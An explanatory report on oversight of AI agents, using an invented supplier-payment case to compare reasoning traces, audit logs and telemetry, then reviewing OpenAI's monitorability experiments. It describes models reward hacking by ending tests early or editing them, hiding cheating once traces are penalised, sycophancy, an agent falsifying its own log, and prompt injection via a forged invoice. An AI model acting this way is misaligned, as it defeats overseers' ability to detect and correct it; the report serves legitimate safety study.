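# Transparency and exposure in the oversight of AI agents

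## Reasoning traces, logs and telemetry, and who can read or change them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment system. The people responsible for an agent seldom watch it work, so they read the text the model wrote while reaching its decisions, stored logs of its actions, and measurements that the surrounding software sends out as it runs. Each is an oversight channel, meaning any record or live stream through which people or monitoring programs learn what an agent is doing. These records often contain personal data, commercial terms and details that would help a thief, and several parties can alter them.

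*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes agents as working in a loop in which the model plans, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. The model only produces output such as text. A program around it, the harness, turns that output into actions and feeds the results back. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, also counts external data sources, memory and planning workflows among the parts of such a system. Any of these parts can produce a record, and a fault in any of them can make a record unreliable.

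### One payment, three records

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, compares each with the purchase order and calls a payment tool. Invoice 4471, for £8,240 from Northfield Timber, gives a different bank account from the one in the company's supplier file. The agent pays the money into the new account.

The first record is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, also called its chain of thought. It might read:

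> Invoice 4471 from Northfield Timber is for £8,240 and matches purchase order 2093. The account on the invoice is 61847718, but the supplier file has 61093302. The email mentions a change of bank last month, so I'll use the new account.

An audit log is a stored record of who did what and when, kept so that people can check events later. Its entry for the same payment could look like this:

```
time          2026-11-12T09:14:07Z
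agent         invoice-agent/3.2
acting for    m.okafor
tool          create_payment
arguments     payee: Northfield Timber; account: 61847718;
              amount: 8240.00 GBP; invoice: 4471
confirmation  m.okafor, chat window, 09:13:40
payment id    pay-0391
```

Telemetry consists of measurements and event records that software sends out automatically while it runs. Engineers use it mainly to find faults and slow spots. A telemetry record of the payment might contain:

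```
gen_ai.operation.name   execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name        create_payment
gen_ai.tool.type        function
gen_ai.tool.call.id     call_8Qd2
start                   09:14:06.912
duration                1.34 s
```

Only the trace contains both the discrepancy between the two accounts and a stated reason for ignoring it. A monitor, a person or program that reads a channel and flags suspected misbehaviour, could have caught the problem by reading the trace before any money moved. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that when models follow planted instructions, their traces often show it, as in "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". OpenAI has measured in experiments how much reading traces helps. But the trace does not prove that the payment went through or that anyone approved it.

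The log entry records the agent's version, the employee it acted for, the exact arguments of the call and the time, which is what an accountant would want. But the entry looks routine, and without the supplier file nobody could tell that 61847718 is the wrong number, or at least a new one.

The telemetry record omits the account and the amount by design. Its field names come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for such data. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as of April 2026, the arguments and results of a tool call are optional fields with a warning about sensitive content. By default the software records no instructions, inputs or outputs. Developers who need them can store the content elsewhere, under separate access rules, and put only a reference in the telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI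 agent and framework spans* add fields for the agent's name, the conversation and the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. The project still marked these formats as in development, and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* have since moved to their own repository, so the names may change. Telemetry is best at showing quantities. If the agent makes four hundred payments in an hour instead of forty, or retries the same call all night, telemetry will probably show it first.

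In practice, the channels overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build logging that captures reasoning traces together with inputs, tool calls, parameters and outcomes. A company that follows this advice may hold all three records of invoice 4471 in one database, which is convenient for investigators but also for anyone who breaks into it.

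### Confidentiality, integrity and oversight value

Confidentiality means that only the intended readers can learn what a record contains. Integrity means that a record is complete, unaltered and made by the source it names. A record's oversight value is how much it improves an overseer's ability to detect, stop or reconstruct misbehaviour. Reconstruction matters even after money has been lost. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditability" to mean that a system lets people establish afterwards whether an action complied with the rules and who was responsible.

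A log that nobody has altered can still be wrong. If a fraudster forged invoice 4471, the log still lists Northfield Timber as the payee, even though the money went to someone else.

The furniture maker might mask bank account numbers in its logs so that contractors who maintain the system cannot collect suppliers' details. A payment to the wrong account would then look identical in the logs to a payment to the right one, and a reviewer going through a month of payments would lack the one field that would reveal the fraud. Masking the numbers in the trace does less harm, because the sentence there still shows that two accounts differed.

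As a compromise, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed design for agents that work across organisations, logs a hash of each tool call's arguments instead of the arguments themselves. A hash is a short value computed from data that changes if the data changes. An auditor who already has the payment details can recompute the hash to check them against the log, but can't use the log alone to find out where the money went. A plain hash also doesn't hide a short number well. An eight-digit account number has only a hundred million possible values, so anyone who knows or can guess the other arguments can have a computer try them all.

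The company could instead log the result of a check, in a field such as "account matches supplier file: no". This tells the reviewer whether the account matches without exposing bank details, though an investigator tracing the money would still need the account number. The program's integrity also matters more, because the field is only as reliable as the program that made the comparison.

Measures that protect a log's integrity can also weaken its confidentiality. The surest way to find a missing log entry is to have a second system keep its own record, but that creates another copy that could be stolen. Keeping logs for a year helps an investigator who starts late, but the data is open to theft throughout that year. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop of thirty experts, describes this as a paradox of traceability,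 in which logging that makes an agent accountable may itself amount to surveillance. One of its examples is a medical agent whose mistakes must be traceable through an audit trail full of intimate patient information.

### Who reads and who writes

The outcome of these conflicts depends on who has access. The table lists the parties for the invoice agent, assuming the furniture maker rents its model from an AI developer as an online service.

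| Party | What it could learn as a reader | What it could falsify as a writer |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Suppliers, prices and account numbers in the prompts and traces that pass through its servers | The summary of a trace that customers see, by leaving out or softening a passage |
| Deploying company | Suppliers' bank details and employees' working habits, from its logs, its telemetry and whatever part of the trace the developer releases | Its own logs, for instance by deleting an embarrassing payment before an audit |
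| User (the employee) | Colleagues' invoices or salaries, if the agent has wider access than the employee does | The request and the confirmation, by giving a false purpose |
| Outside reviewer | Business dealings unrelated to the payment under review, if the company hands over whole logs | Normally nothing beyond its own findings |
| Court | Whatever it can order the holder to produce, including records about people who have no part in the case | Normally nothing, though an order can stop the holder from deleting records |
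| Intruder | Account numbers, passwords left in logs, and which payments escape checks | Anything the stolen credentials can write to, including the evidence of the break-in |
| The agent | What the monitor looks for, if logs or alerts are within reach of its tools | Its trace, and any log entry it composes: it could omit a payment or enter an approval nobody gave |
| Surrounding software | Everything that passes through it, which matters if its maker collects data | Log entries and telemetry, when a bug or a tampered component drops or mislabels them |
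| Outsiders whose text the agent processes | Whatever the agent puts in its replies | The content of records, through false bank details or instructions aimed at an AI that later reads them |

The last row is easy to overlook. Whoever wrote invoice 4471 has no password to any of the furniture maker's systems, but their words and account number are now in the company's trace and log.

The agent's own log can also be incomplete. If an agent pays five invoices and logs only four, the log has no visible gap, and by default nothing outside it records each of the agent's actions. Signing the entries or chaining them together with hashes exposes later changes but cannot supply an entry that the agent never wrote. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through a similar case about emails. It therefore treats completeness as a separate test and borrows a method from financial auditing,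 comparing the log with a record that the agent cannot write. The furniture maker could use its bank statement. A log entry with no matching payment points to an event that never happened, and a payment with no log entry points to an omission.

The line "confirmation: m.okafor, chat window" calls for the same suspicion. Companies commonly have one person approve a payment and another make it, and keep the approval in an independent record. Here the confirmation came from the agent's own chat interface, so it is evidence that someone clicked a button under Okafor's account, but not that Okafor approved this particular bank account. Evidence of that approval would require, as Zhao argues, a separate authorisation system that issues a permission naming the recipient before the payment, and even then the record would not show what Okafor understood. Standards do not yet close this gap. A September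 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, lists seven minimum fields for agents' audit records. Zhao points out that these include the action an agent requested but omit details such as its recipient.

Oversight requires more than access to a good record. Jenkins and colleagues add that the responsible person needs the power to intervene, the authority to use it and a procedure to follow. Okafor may see only the message "Invoice 4471 paid". The vendor that supplied the agent may have the log, and the money may be gone before anyone asks to see it.

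### Why a trace may not match the computation behind it

The trace of invoice 4471 describes the agent noticing a new account, finding a reason in the email and going ahead, but the model may have arrived at the payment in some other way. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a trace as faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. The way models produce text does not guarantee that their traces are faithful.

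*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to explain why the text a language model produces as it reasons need not describe its computation. A person is working on a problem at a whiteboard, but their memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, they can read the board and add a single word. They would write whatever helps them continue in the next interval. Much of their mental work would never reach the board, and some of the notes might be in a private shorthand. A language model is in a comparable position. It produces one token at a time, and only the text so far carries over to the next step, where the model uses it to continue the computation.

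The second illustration uses the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from those before it. To get 42, it multiplies the first number by the fifth, the second by the fourth and so on, then adds the products: 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The list of the first five numbers contains everything the program needs for this step, but it does not show the method. The program could also add ten to every number it stores and subtract ten whenever it reads one back. The stored list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. The program would work as before, but a reader who assumed these were the actual values would be wrong about all of them.

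So the sentence about a change of bank may be the agent's reason for the payment, or it may be plausible text that played no part in the decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can also settle on an answer early and keep writing text that looks like deliberation. Even a faithful trace can be wrong, because the email the agent relied on may be a lie.

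Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace may still be informative. On hard problems, today's models have to use the written text as working memory, so some of their real reasoning must pass through it, and by default people can read it. On easier problems, models often write their reasoning down anyway, though this tendency may not last. Choosing between two account numbers is easy enough that the model could do it without writing anything about it. A clean trace is therefore weak evidence that a payment is sound, but a suspicious line is still good reason to stop the payment.

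### Several agents, several logs

The furniture maker might divide the work among three agents. One reads the email and passes on "Northfield Timber, £8,240, account 61847718". The second compares the amount with the purchase order and adds "verified". The third sees "verified" and pays the invoice. Each agent's log is accurate, and each trace looks sensible on its own. The fault is in how the agents worked together. The second verified only the amount, the third treated the whole invoice as verified, and none of them compared the account with the supplier file.

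Reid and colleagues observe that in multi-agent systems the reasoning is spread over several agents and handoffs, so no single log contains all of it. They distinguish three ways the search for a cause of harm can fail. Part of the record may be missing, the record may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from a combination of actions that were each reasonable. Better record-keeping helps with the first two. In the third case, investigators can attribute the harm only to the agents as a group.

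To join the logs, every system has to record the same reference for the same payment, such as pay-0391. Reid and colleagues also want each running copy of an agent to have its own identifier, since three copies of one program would otherwise be indistinguishable in the logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns the task of keeping audit trails coherent to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that hands out work among the agents. Inside the furniture maker, it is clear who that is. But if Northfield Timber sends its invoices through its own agent, part of the record is in Northfield's log, and the two companies may have no common operator to ask for it.

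## OpenAI's experiments on reading and penalising reasoning traces

The trace was the most revealing record of invoice 4471, but we can't tell from one invented invoice how often traces help a monitor, or by how much. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has measured this in two large studies. In the first, it also tested what happens when training penalises a model for what it writes in its trace.

### Cheating on coding tests, with and without the trace

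Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score, or reward, by exploiting a gap between what the score measures and what the designers wanted. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues compared reward hacking to a 1902 scheme in Hanoi, in which the government paid residents for every rat tail they handed in and people started farming rats.

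The researchers watched one of OpenAI's most advanced models while it was still in training. For each task, the model received a software project with something missing and earned its reward by passing all the unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right results. The model alternated between writing out its reasoning, reading files and editing them. The team used GPT-4o, an older and weaker OpenAI model, as a monitor, with written instructions to look for attempts to get past the tests without doing the work.

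Two cheats spread to nearly every task. In one, the model used a bug to end the program before all the tests had run. In the other, its code triggered an error that made the testing software skip tests. Both cheats use recognisable code, so once the team knew about them, it could find them with a simple text search and use the results as an answer key. The researchers then compared two versions of the monitor. One received only the model's tool calls and final outputs, and the other also received the trace.

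| | Actions only | Actions and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, early exit | 40% | 93% |
| Recall, skipped tests | 80% | 97% |
| Recall, both cheats | 60% | 95% |
| Precision, both cheats (approximate) | 81% | 77% |

Recall is the share of real cheats that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Out of 100 cheats, the monitor without the trace missed 40 and the monitor with it missed 5. The precision figures are probably too low for both. The monitors checked for any kind of misbehaviour, but the answer key covered only two kinds, so a correct flag on any other kind counted as a mistake.

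The trace helps because code that ends a program early can be legitimate, and the model's reason for writing it may appear only in the trace. The model often wrote that reason in plain English. OpenAI's short account of the study, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), quotes traces containing the words "Let's hack".

The monitor ran live, and the team used its alerts to find and fix the bugs that made cheating possible. It flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them, and the early exit at about the same time. It also caught the model using rarer cheats, such as writing placeholder functions where test coverage was poor and recovering reference solutions from files someone had forgotten to delete. But the 95% applies only to two crude cheats that are obvious in the code. No one can measure how well the monitor catches cheats that remain undiscovered,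 and Baker and colleagues accept that there may be many of these.

GPT-4o was a much weaker programmer than the model it was checking. Even the still weaker GPT-4o-mini caught a useful share of the cheats. This is encouraging for overseers who have to use a small, trusted model to check a stronger, untrusted one.

### Making the monitor's verdict part of the reward

Baker and colleagues also tried lowering the reward whenever a monitor detected cheating in the trace, using a less advanced model in the same kind of coding tasks. To make cheating easy to measure, they let the model edit the tests, although they had instructed it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed all the tests as the model had left them but failed at least one after the researchers undid the model's changes. They gave the monitor, again GPT-4o, only the trace, so that they could isolate the penalty's effect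 on the trace.

Under ordinary training, the model soon learned to cheat, and its traces showed it. By halfway through training, the monitor detected close to 100% of the cheating. A second copy of the model earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor raised no flag. This copy produced more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor detected nearly none of that cheating. Its traces now read like ordinary debugging before the model edited a test to make it pass.

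In a hypothetical example of how this can happen, a model attempts one hard task 100 times, and the monitor flags every trace that contains a plan to cheat and no others.

| Attempt | Number | Rewarded by the tests alone | Rewarded by tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Cheats, with the plan written in the trace | 50 | Yes | No |
| Cheats, with no plan in the trace | 6 | Yes | Yes |
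| Fails the tests | 40 | No | No |

With the tests alone, training reinforces 60 attempts, 50 of which are cheats with a written plan. Adding the monitor leaves ten, made up of four genuine solutions and six cheats without a written plan. All ten receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour the genuine solutions, and the next round contains more of both kinds. Which kind grows faster depends on which is easier for the model to learn, and on a hard task that may well be cheating. After enough rounds, the written plans disappear but some cheating remains. Because the penalty applies only to cheats with a written plan, it could eliminate cheating only if the model were unable to cheat without writing one.

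The experiment allowed a simple cheat that needed little written reasoning. The result also depended on a monitor that ignored the model's actions. A monitor that read the edited test would have been much more likely to catch the cheat. The result may not carry over to complicated frauds, which may need planning that the model can't do without writing it down. Baker and colleagues expect this need for written planning to offer less protection as models become able to do more without a readable trace.

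For roughly the first quarter of training, the penalised model was clearly better, solving more tasks properly and cheating no more than the unpenalised one. Then its undetected cheating rose quickly. A developer who wanted to stop training before that point would need a way to measure cheating independently of the monitor. The researchers had built tasks that allowed this, but most real work does not, and the monitor's own figures would look excellent just as it stopped detecting the cheating.

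OpenAI also tried using the monitor without changing the training, to discard flagged attempts and request new ones, up to 32 times. Midway through training, the ordinary model often failed to produce any attempt that the monitor accepted. This is inconvenient, but the developer can see from it that something is wrong. The penalised model always produced an attempt that the monitor accepted, but some of the accepted attempts were cheats.

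OpenAI concluded that developers of advanced models should not apply strong training pressure directly to traces. Other kinds of pressure are harder to avoid. A developer that shows raw traces to users has a reason to train the model to make those traces comply with its content rules, which is one argument for showing users a summary instead. Even training a model to keep private data out of its trace puts pressure on the text. Rewarding short traces to save money may push more of the reasoning into the network's internal calculations. Baker and colleagues also worried about their own bug fixes, because repairing the faults that the monitor exposed gave any cheats it missed a better chance of surviving.

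### How the December 2025 study measured monitorability

Two cheats in coding tasks are a narrow basis for trusting traces in general. The follow-up, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), used 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, or task settings, in total. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. These can be misconduct, such as deception, or something harmless, such as the use of a particular hint.

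This is an easier standard than faithfulness to everything that went on inside the model. Baker and colleagues had argued that a developer can't observe the "true" reasoning to compare with the trace but can often check what the agent did. If a monitor predicts the behaviour correctly from the trace, the trace contained the necessary information and the monitor could understand it. If one monitor fails and another succeeds, the problem was legibility, as when a trace is in French and the monitor reads only English. If every monitor fails, it's hard to say whether the information was missing or unreadable.

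There are three types of evaluation. In an intervention evaluation, researchers change something in the agent's surroundings and ask the monitor whether the change affected the result. For the invoice agent, they could run the same payment with and without the email about a new bank. If the agent pays the new account only when the email is present, a good monitor should be able to tell from the trace that the email was the cause. This tests whether the monitor can find out why the agent acted as it did, which is harder than noticing what it did.

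A process evaluation uses tasks with only a few possible routes to the answer, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Human experts list the routes in advance, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. An outcome-property evaluation checks something researchers can measure in the result. The March study was of this type, since the monitor had to determine whether the model had cheated on the tests.

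The score for each evaluation is called G-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a later study that uses the same measure, gives the formula:

G-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is another name for recall. The true negative rate is the share of cases without the property that the monitor does not flag. Suppose the invoice agent relied on the email in 100 runs and ignored it in another 100. If a monitor flags 80 of the first group and does not flag 90 of the second, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

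G-mean² multiplies the true positive rate by the true negative rate, so a monitor can't score well by giving every run the same verdict. A monitor that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0, as does one that never flags anything. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. By contrast, if only one run in 100 is bad, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. But G-mean² doesn't account for how rare bad runs are, which matters a great deal once people have to read the alerts.

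### Longer traces, smaller models and follow-up questions

OpenAI found that monitors that read the reasoning trace did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Most of the advanced models in the study were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Their monitorability was very poor on Scruples, a task about sycophancy, in which a model changes its behaviour to please the user. An AI office assistant that approves a doubtful invoice because its user seems to want it approved might leave equally little evidence in its trace.

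Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Monitors did better when they were more capable or had more time to reason. In tests on OpenAI's o4-mini, extra reasoning helped the monitor more when it had access to the model's reasoning trace than when it saw only the model's actions, which gave it less to find.

The study also examined two possible threats to these results. The first was reinforcement learning itself, which might lead a model to write down less of its reasoning even without a penalty on the trace. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little, though two runs can't rule out a decline with much more training.

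The second was model size. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it may need to write less. OpenAI trained a series of models with computing budgets varying by a factor of about a hundred, let each reason for different lengths of time, and compared models that were equally good at science questions, mathematics and programming. A developer could often replace a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The smaller model was nearly as capable and much easier to monitor, but it used more computing power.

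OpenAI calls this cost the monitorability tax. Baker and colleagues had used the term more broadly, for any performance or money a developer gives up to keep traces useful. The furniture maker would pay the tax by running a smaller model that wrote several paragraphs about each invoice. Its bill would rise and each payment might take longer, though OpenAI's comparison did not include this delay. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, and the capability tests resembled the training tasks.

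OpenAI also tested asking a model a follow-up question after it had finished, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", while keeping the original conversation and trace in place. The monitor then read both the old trace and the new one. Averaged over four OpenAI reasoning models, this improved monitorability, especially where the first trace had been short, and repeating the question helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw the model's reply to the question but not the new trace. The models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies, which is a good reason not to treat an agent's own explanation as a substitute for its trace.

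OpenAI describes the follow-up results as preliminary. A practical advantage of the method is that an overseer can limit the questions, and the extra computing they require, to runs that look suspicious. But each question creates more text about the customer's business, which someone must store and protect.

Several limits apply to all of the study's scores. Each evaluation covers one aspect of behaviour, and many others remain untested. The tasks may be unrealistic, and models may recognise them as tests. Monitors also become harder to test as models behave better, because researchers need examples of misconduct to find out whether a monitor can detect it. If a model seldom misbehaves in tests, researchers have to test the monitor on harmless properties instead, and it is unclear how well success on those predicts success on real misconduct.

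### Traces that reached the graders by accident

OpenAI's advice against pressure on traces depends on a developer knowing what its graders are shown. In 2026 it emerged that both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had sometimes been wrong about this. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, collects the cases that Anthropic disclosed. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) A technical error exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate fault had already exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 traces, mostly near the end of training.

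Redwood suggests that reading 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. For the smaller fault, which Redwood puts at under 0.01% of samples, the same check would find nothing at least 99% of the time. A more thorough, automated test would change only the trace and check whether the reward changes. If it does, the grader must have had access to the trace.

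The harm from the accidents is hard to establish. Redwood thinks that the Claude models write down noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, doubts that the accidents are the main reason. He suspects that training on the answers also changes the traces, because the models don't sharply separate their reasoning from their answers. Anthropic relied little on traces when it argued that the models were safe, which limits the damage to that argument.

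The same article praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect it automatically, searched its past training runs and found that it had made the mistake too. It showed Redwood a draft of its findings before publishing them in May 2026. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This grader could see the model's reasoning while it scored the work but, unlike the monitor in the 2025 experiment, had not been set up to punish suspicious thoughts.

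OpenAI gave two main reasons to think that little harm had resulted. Access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability, measured as in the December study, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. The company repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on monitorability, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

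Redwood Research considered this moderately strong evidence. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one in 1,000 of the affected traces, and the grader marked it down each time, the penalty would apply to 15 traces in every million. Training might then teach the model to stop mentioning such a wish without changing its other traces or its monitorability score. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed something of this kind.

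The score could remain a fair guide to whether a monitor would catch the model doing damage, since the reasoning behind a harmful action might still be visible. But developers would have lost an early sign that the model had goals they didn't want.

Outsiders can't settle the question with what OpenAI has published. How much a weak pressure changes a model depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. The company reported experiments with deliberate pressure on traces, and all but one involved more affected samples than the released models had. Redwood accepted the experiments as good evidence for the properties they measured, but they did not measure models' willingness to mention unwanted goals. Readers who trust OpenAI to have reported fairly will find the case reasonable, though the reviewer thought it would not convince anyone who assumed the company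 had chosen its evidence selectively.

### Models' growing control over their traces

A trace can become less informative through accidental pressure, or because a model gains deliberate control over what it writes there. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as writing it entirely in lowercase. Following these harmless instructions is a proxy for the ability to deliberately shape a trace to mislead a reader, which is hard to test directly.

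The models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it. Larger models had somewhat more control, and telling a model that it was being monitored raised compliance slightly. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning lowered it. In one small open model, control fell by more than a factor of ten during training. OpenAI took the results as good news for monitoring, but said it did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

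Control over reasoning traces was much higher in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, compares traces of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of them, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning, whereas it had decreased in the March results.

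OpenAI has not found the cause of the increase in control. It is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of traces took place, though this was an obvious possibility after the accidents earlier in the year. It is also "quite confident" that Astra's architecture does not explain the increase. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", in which the network repeats some of its internal steps, and that safety experts feared this would hasten the loss of readable reasoning. The evidence from small open models of this type is mixed. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), monitors that saw only actions did much worse than those that saw traces, just as with ordinary models. When the researchers pressured the models to conceal things, more repetition made the traces less useful on tasks in logic, science and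 engineering, but made little difference on five others.

OpenAI did find that as control increased, so did models' ability to work without written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect traces to be informative, one of which was that models have to use the text as working memory on hard problems. The finding weakens that reason because fewer problems are now hard enough to require written reasoning.

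OpenAI also ran the December 2025 evaluations on Astra, without encouraging it to hide anything. Astra's traces gave monitors less information than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less. Its traces were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence that a monitor needed. Most of the difference disappeared among longer traces. It remained in one set of health questions, where a patient's opinion changed the model's answers but the trace gave a rationale that appeared unrelated to the patient. The trace of invoice 4471 could fail in the same way, by listing sound reasons for the payment without mentioning the email that had swayed the decision.

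Astra's actions, by contrast, were somewhat easier to interpret than Sol's, partly because its final answers more often acknowledged using a hint. Monitors that could read traces still did substantially better than monitors that could not, though the gap has narrowed.

OpenAI released the model anyway, on the ground that it behaved better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model could receive fewer flags because it behaves better or because its misbehaviour is harder to see, so this figure needs support from tests that don't depend on a monitor reading the trace. Other alignment tests by OpenAI also suggest that Astra behaves better. The company has said that it won't accept a decline in monitorability beyond a certain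 limit, which it hasn't specified, without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

The pattern extends beyond one company's model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than expected.

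Training may be able to reverse part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewarded a model for traces that a monitor could use. On a set of short programming tasks, the monitor's detection rate for target cases rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, give or take about seven points, though it still missed most of them. On Scruples, the share of traces that mentioned what the monitor needed rose from 15% to 19%, which could be chance. The training also puts direct pressure on traces, which the paper on the 2025 experiment warned against, although here the pressure is towards saying more.

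### How many innocent records a good monitor exposes

With Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of the model's tool-use traffic, inside the company and among its customers. At that scale, even a very good monitor produces many false alarms.

A hypothetical service handles one million agent runs a day, of which one in 10,000 is bad. Its monitor catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones.

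| | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Good | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,089 | 989,911 |

The monitor's G-mean² is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, which is excellent, yet fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If people review every alarm, they read about 10,000 innocent records a day to find 90 bad ones. At five minutes each, that is full-time work for about 105 people. Some of the innocent records will be traces like the one for invoice 4471, which contains a supplier's name, prices and bank details, and people will read them only because of a false alarm.

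The March 2025 monitor looked much more precise because the two cheats had spread to nearly every task in its data, so most of its alarms were bound to be right. In ordinary use, where misconduct is rare, a far larger share of its alarms would be false. For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one good run in 11,000, instead of one in 100.

A second automated check could examine the flagged runs before any person does, perhaps by asking the agent a follow-up question. If it also caught 90% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones, people would see about 81 bad runs and 100 good ones, and nine more bad runs would be missed. This calculation assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both are similar models reading the same trace.

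IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI already shows human reviewers only the interactions that appear problematic, and that it can't yet say with confidence how much misconduct its monitoring misses in open-ended real use. Checking this by hand would mean reading records that the monitor had passed. In the example, ten of those 989,911 records are bad runs, so reviewers picking at random would have to read about 99,000 records for each bad run they found, nearly all from customers whose agents had done nothing wrong.

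## Hidden reasoning traces and the copying of models

The monitors in OpenAI's experiments could read raw reasoning traces because OpenAI ran the models, but paying customers generally can't. OpenAI announced that it would withhold the traces when it introduced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024, six months before it published the first of the experiments. Users would get o1's answer and a model-written summary of its reasoning.

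### OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's traces

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), cites user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring as reasons for hiding the trace. OpenAI hoped that a hidden trace would let it "read the mind" of the model and look, for example, for signs that it was manipulating a user. For this to work, the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI said it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences" into the trace. Without such training, the trace may contain offensive or alarming passages, which OpenAI did not want to show users.

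OpenAI conceded that the decision had disadvantages, and tried to offset some of them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas in its answer. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that customers pay for the hidden tokens without seeing them. Hiding the traces also makes an agent harder to correct, because the misunderstanding behind a mistake may appear only in the trace.

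The monitoring argument doesn't by itself require secrecy, because showing a trace to a user doesn't change the model the way training on it does. OpenAI could have shown every trace and trained on none of them. Hiding the traces removes the temptation to clean them up through training, but filtering what users see and forbidding training on the originals would also remove it. Secrecy also didn't keep traces free of training pressure, since OpenAI and Anthropic both later exposed some to graders by accident.

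In the same announcement, OpenAI attributes o1's safety to "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought". It may have taught the model to reason about its rules without ever scoring a trace for obeying them, which would be consistent with its promise to leave the trace alone. OpenAI did not explain how the two statements fit together, and outsiders had few traces they could use to check.

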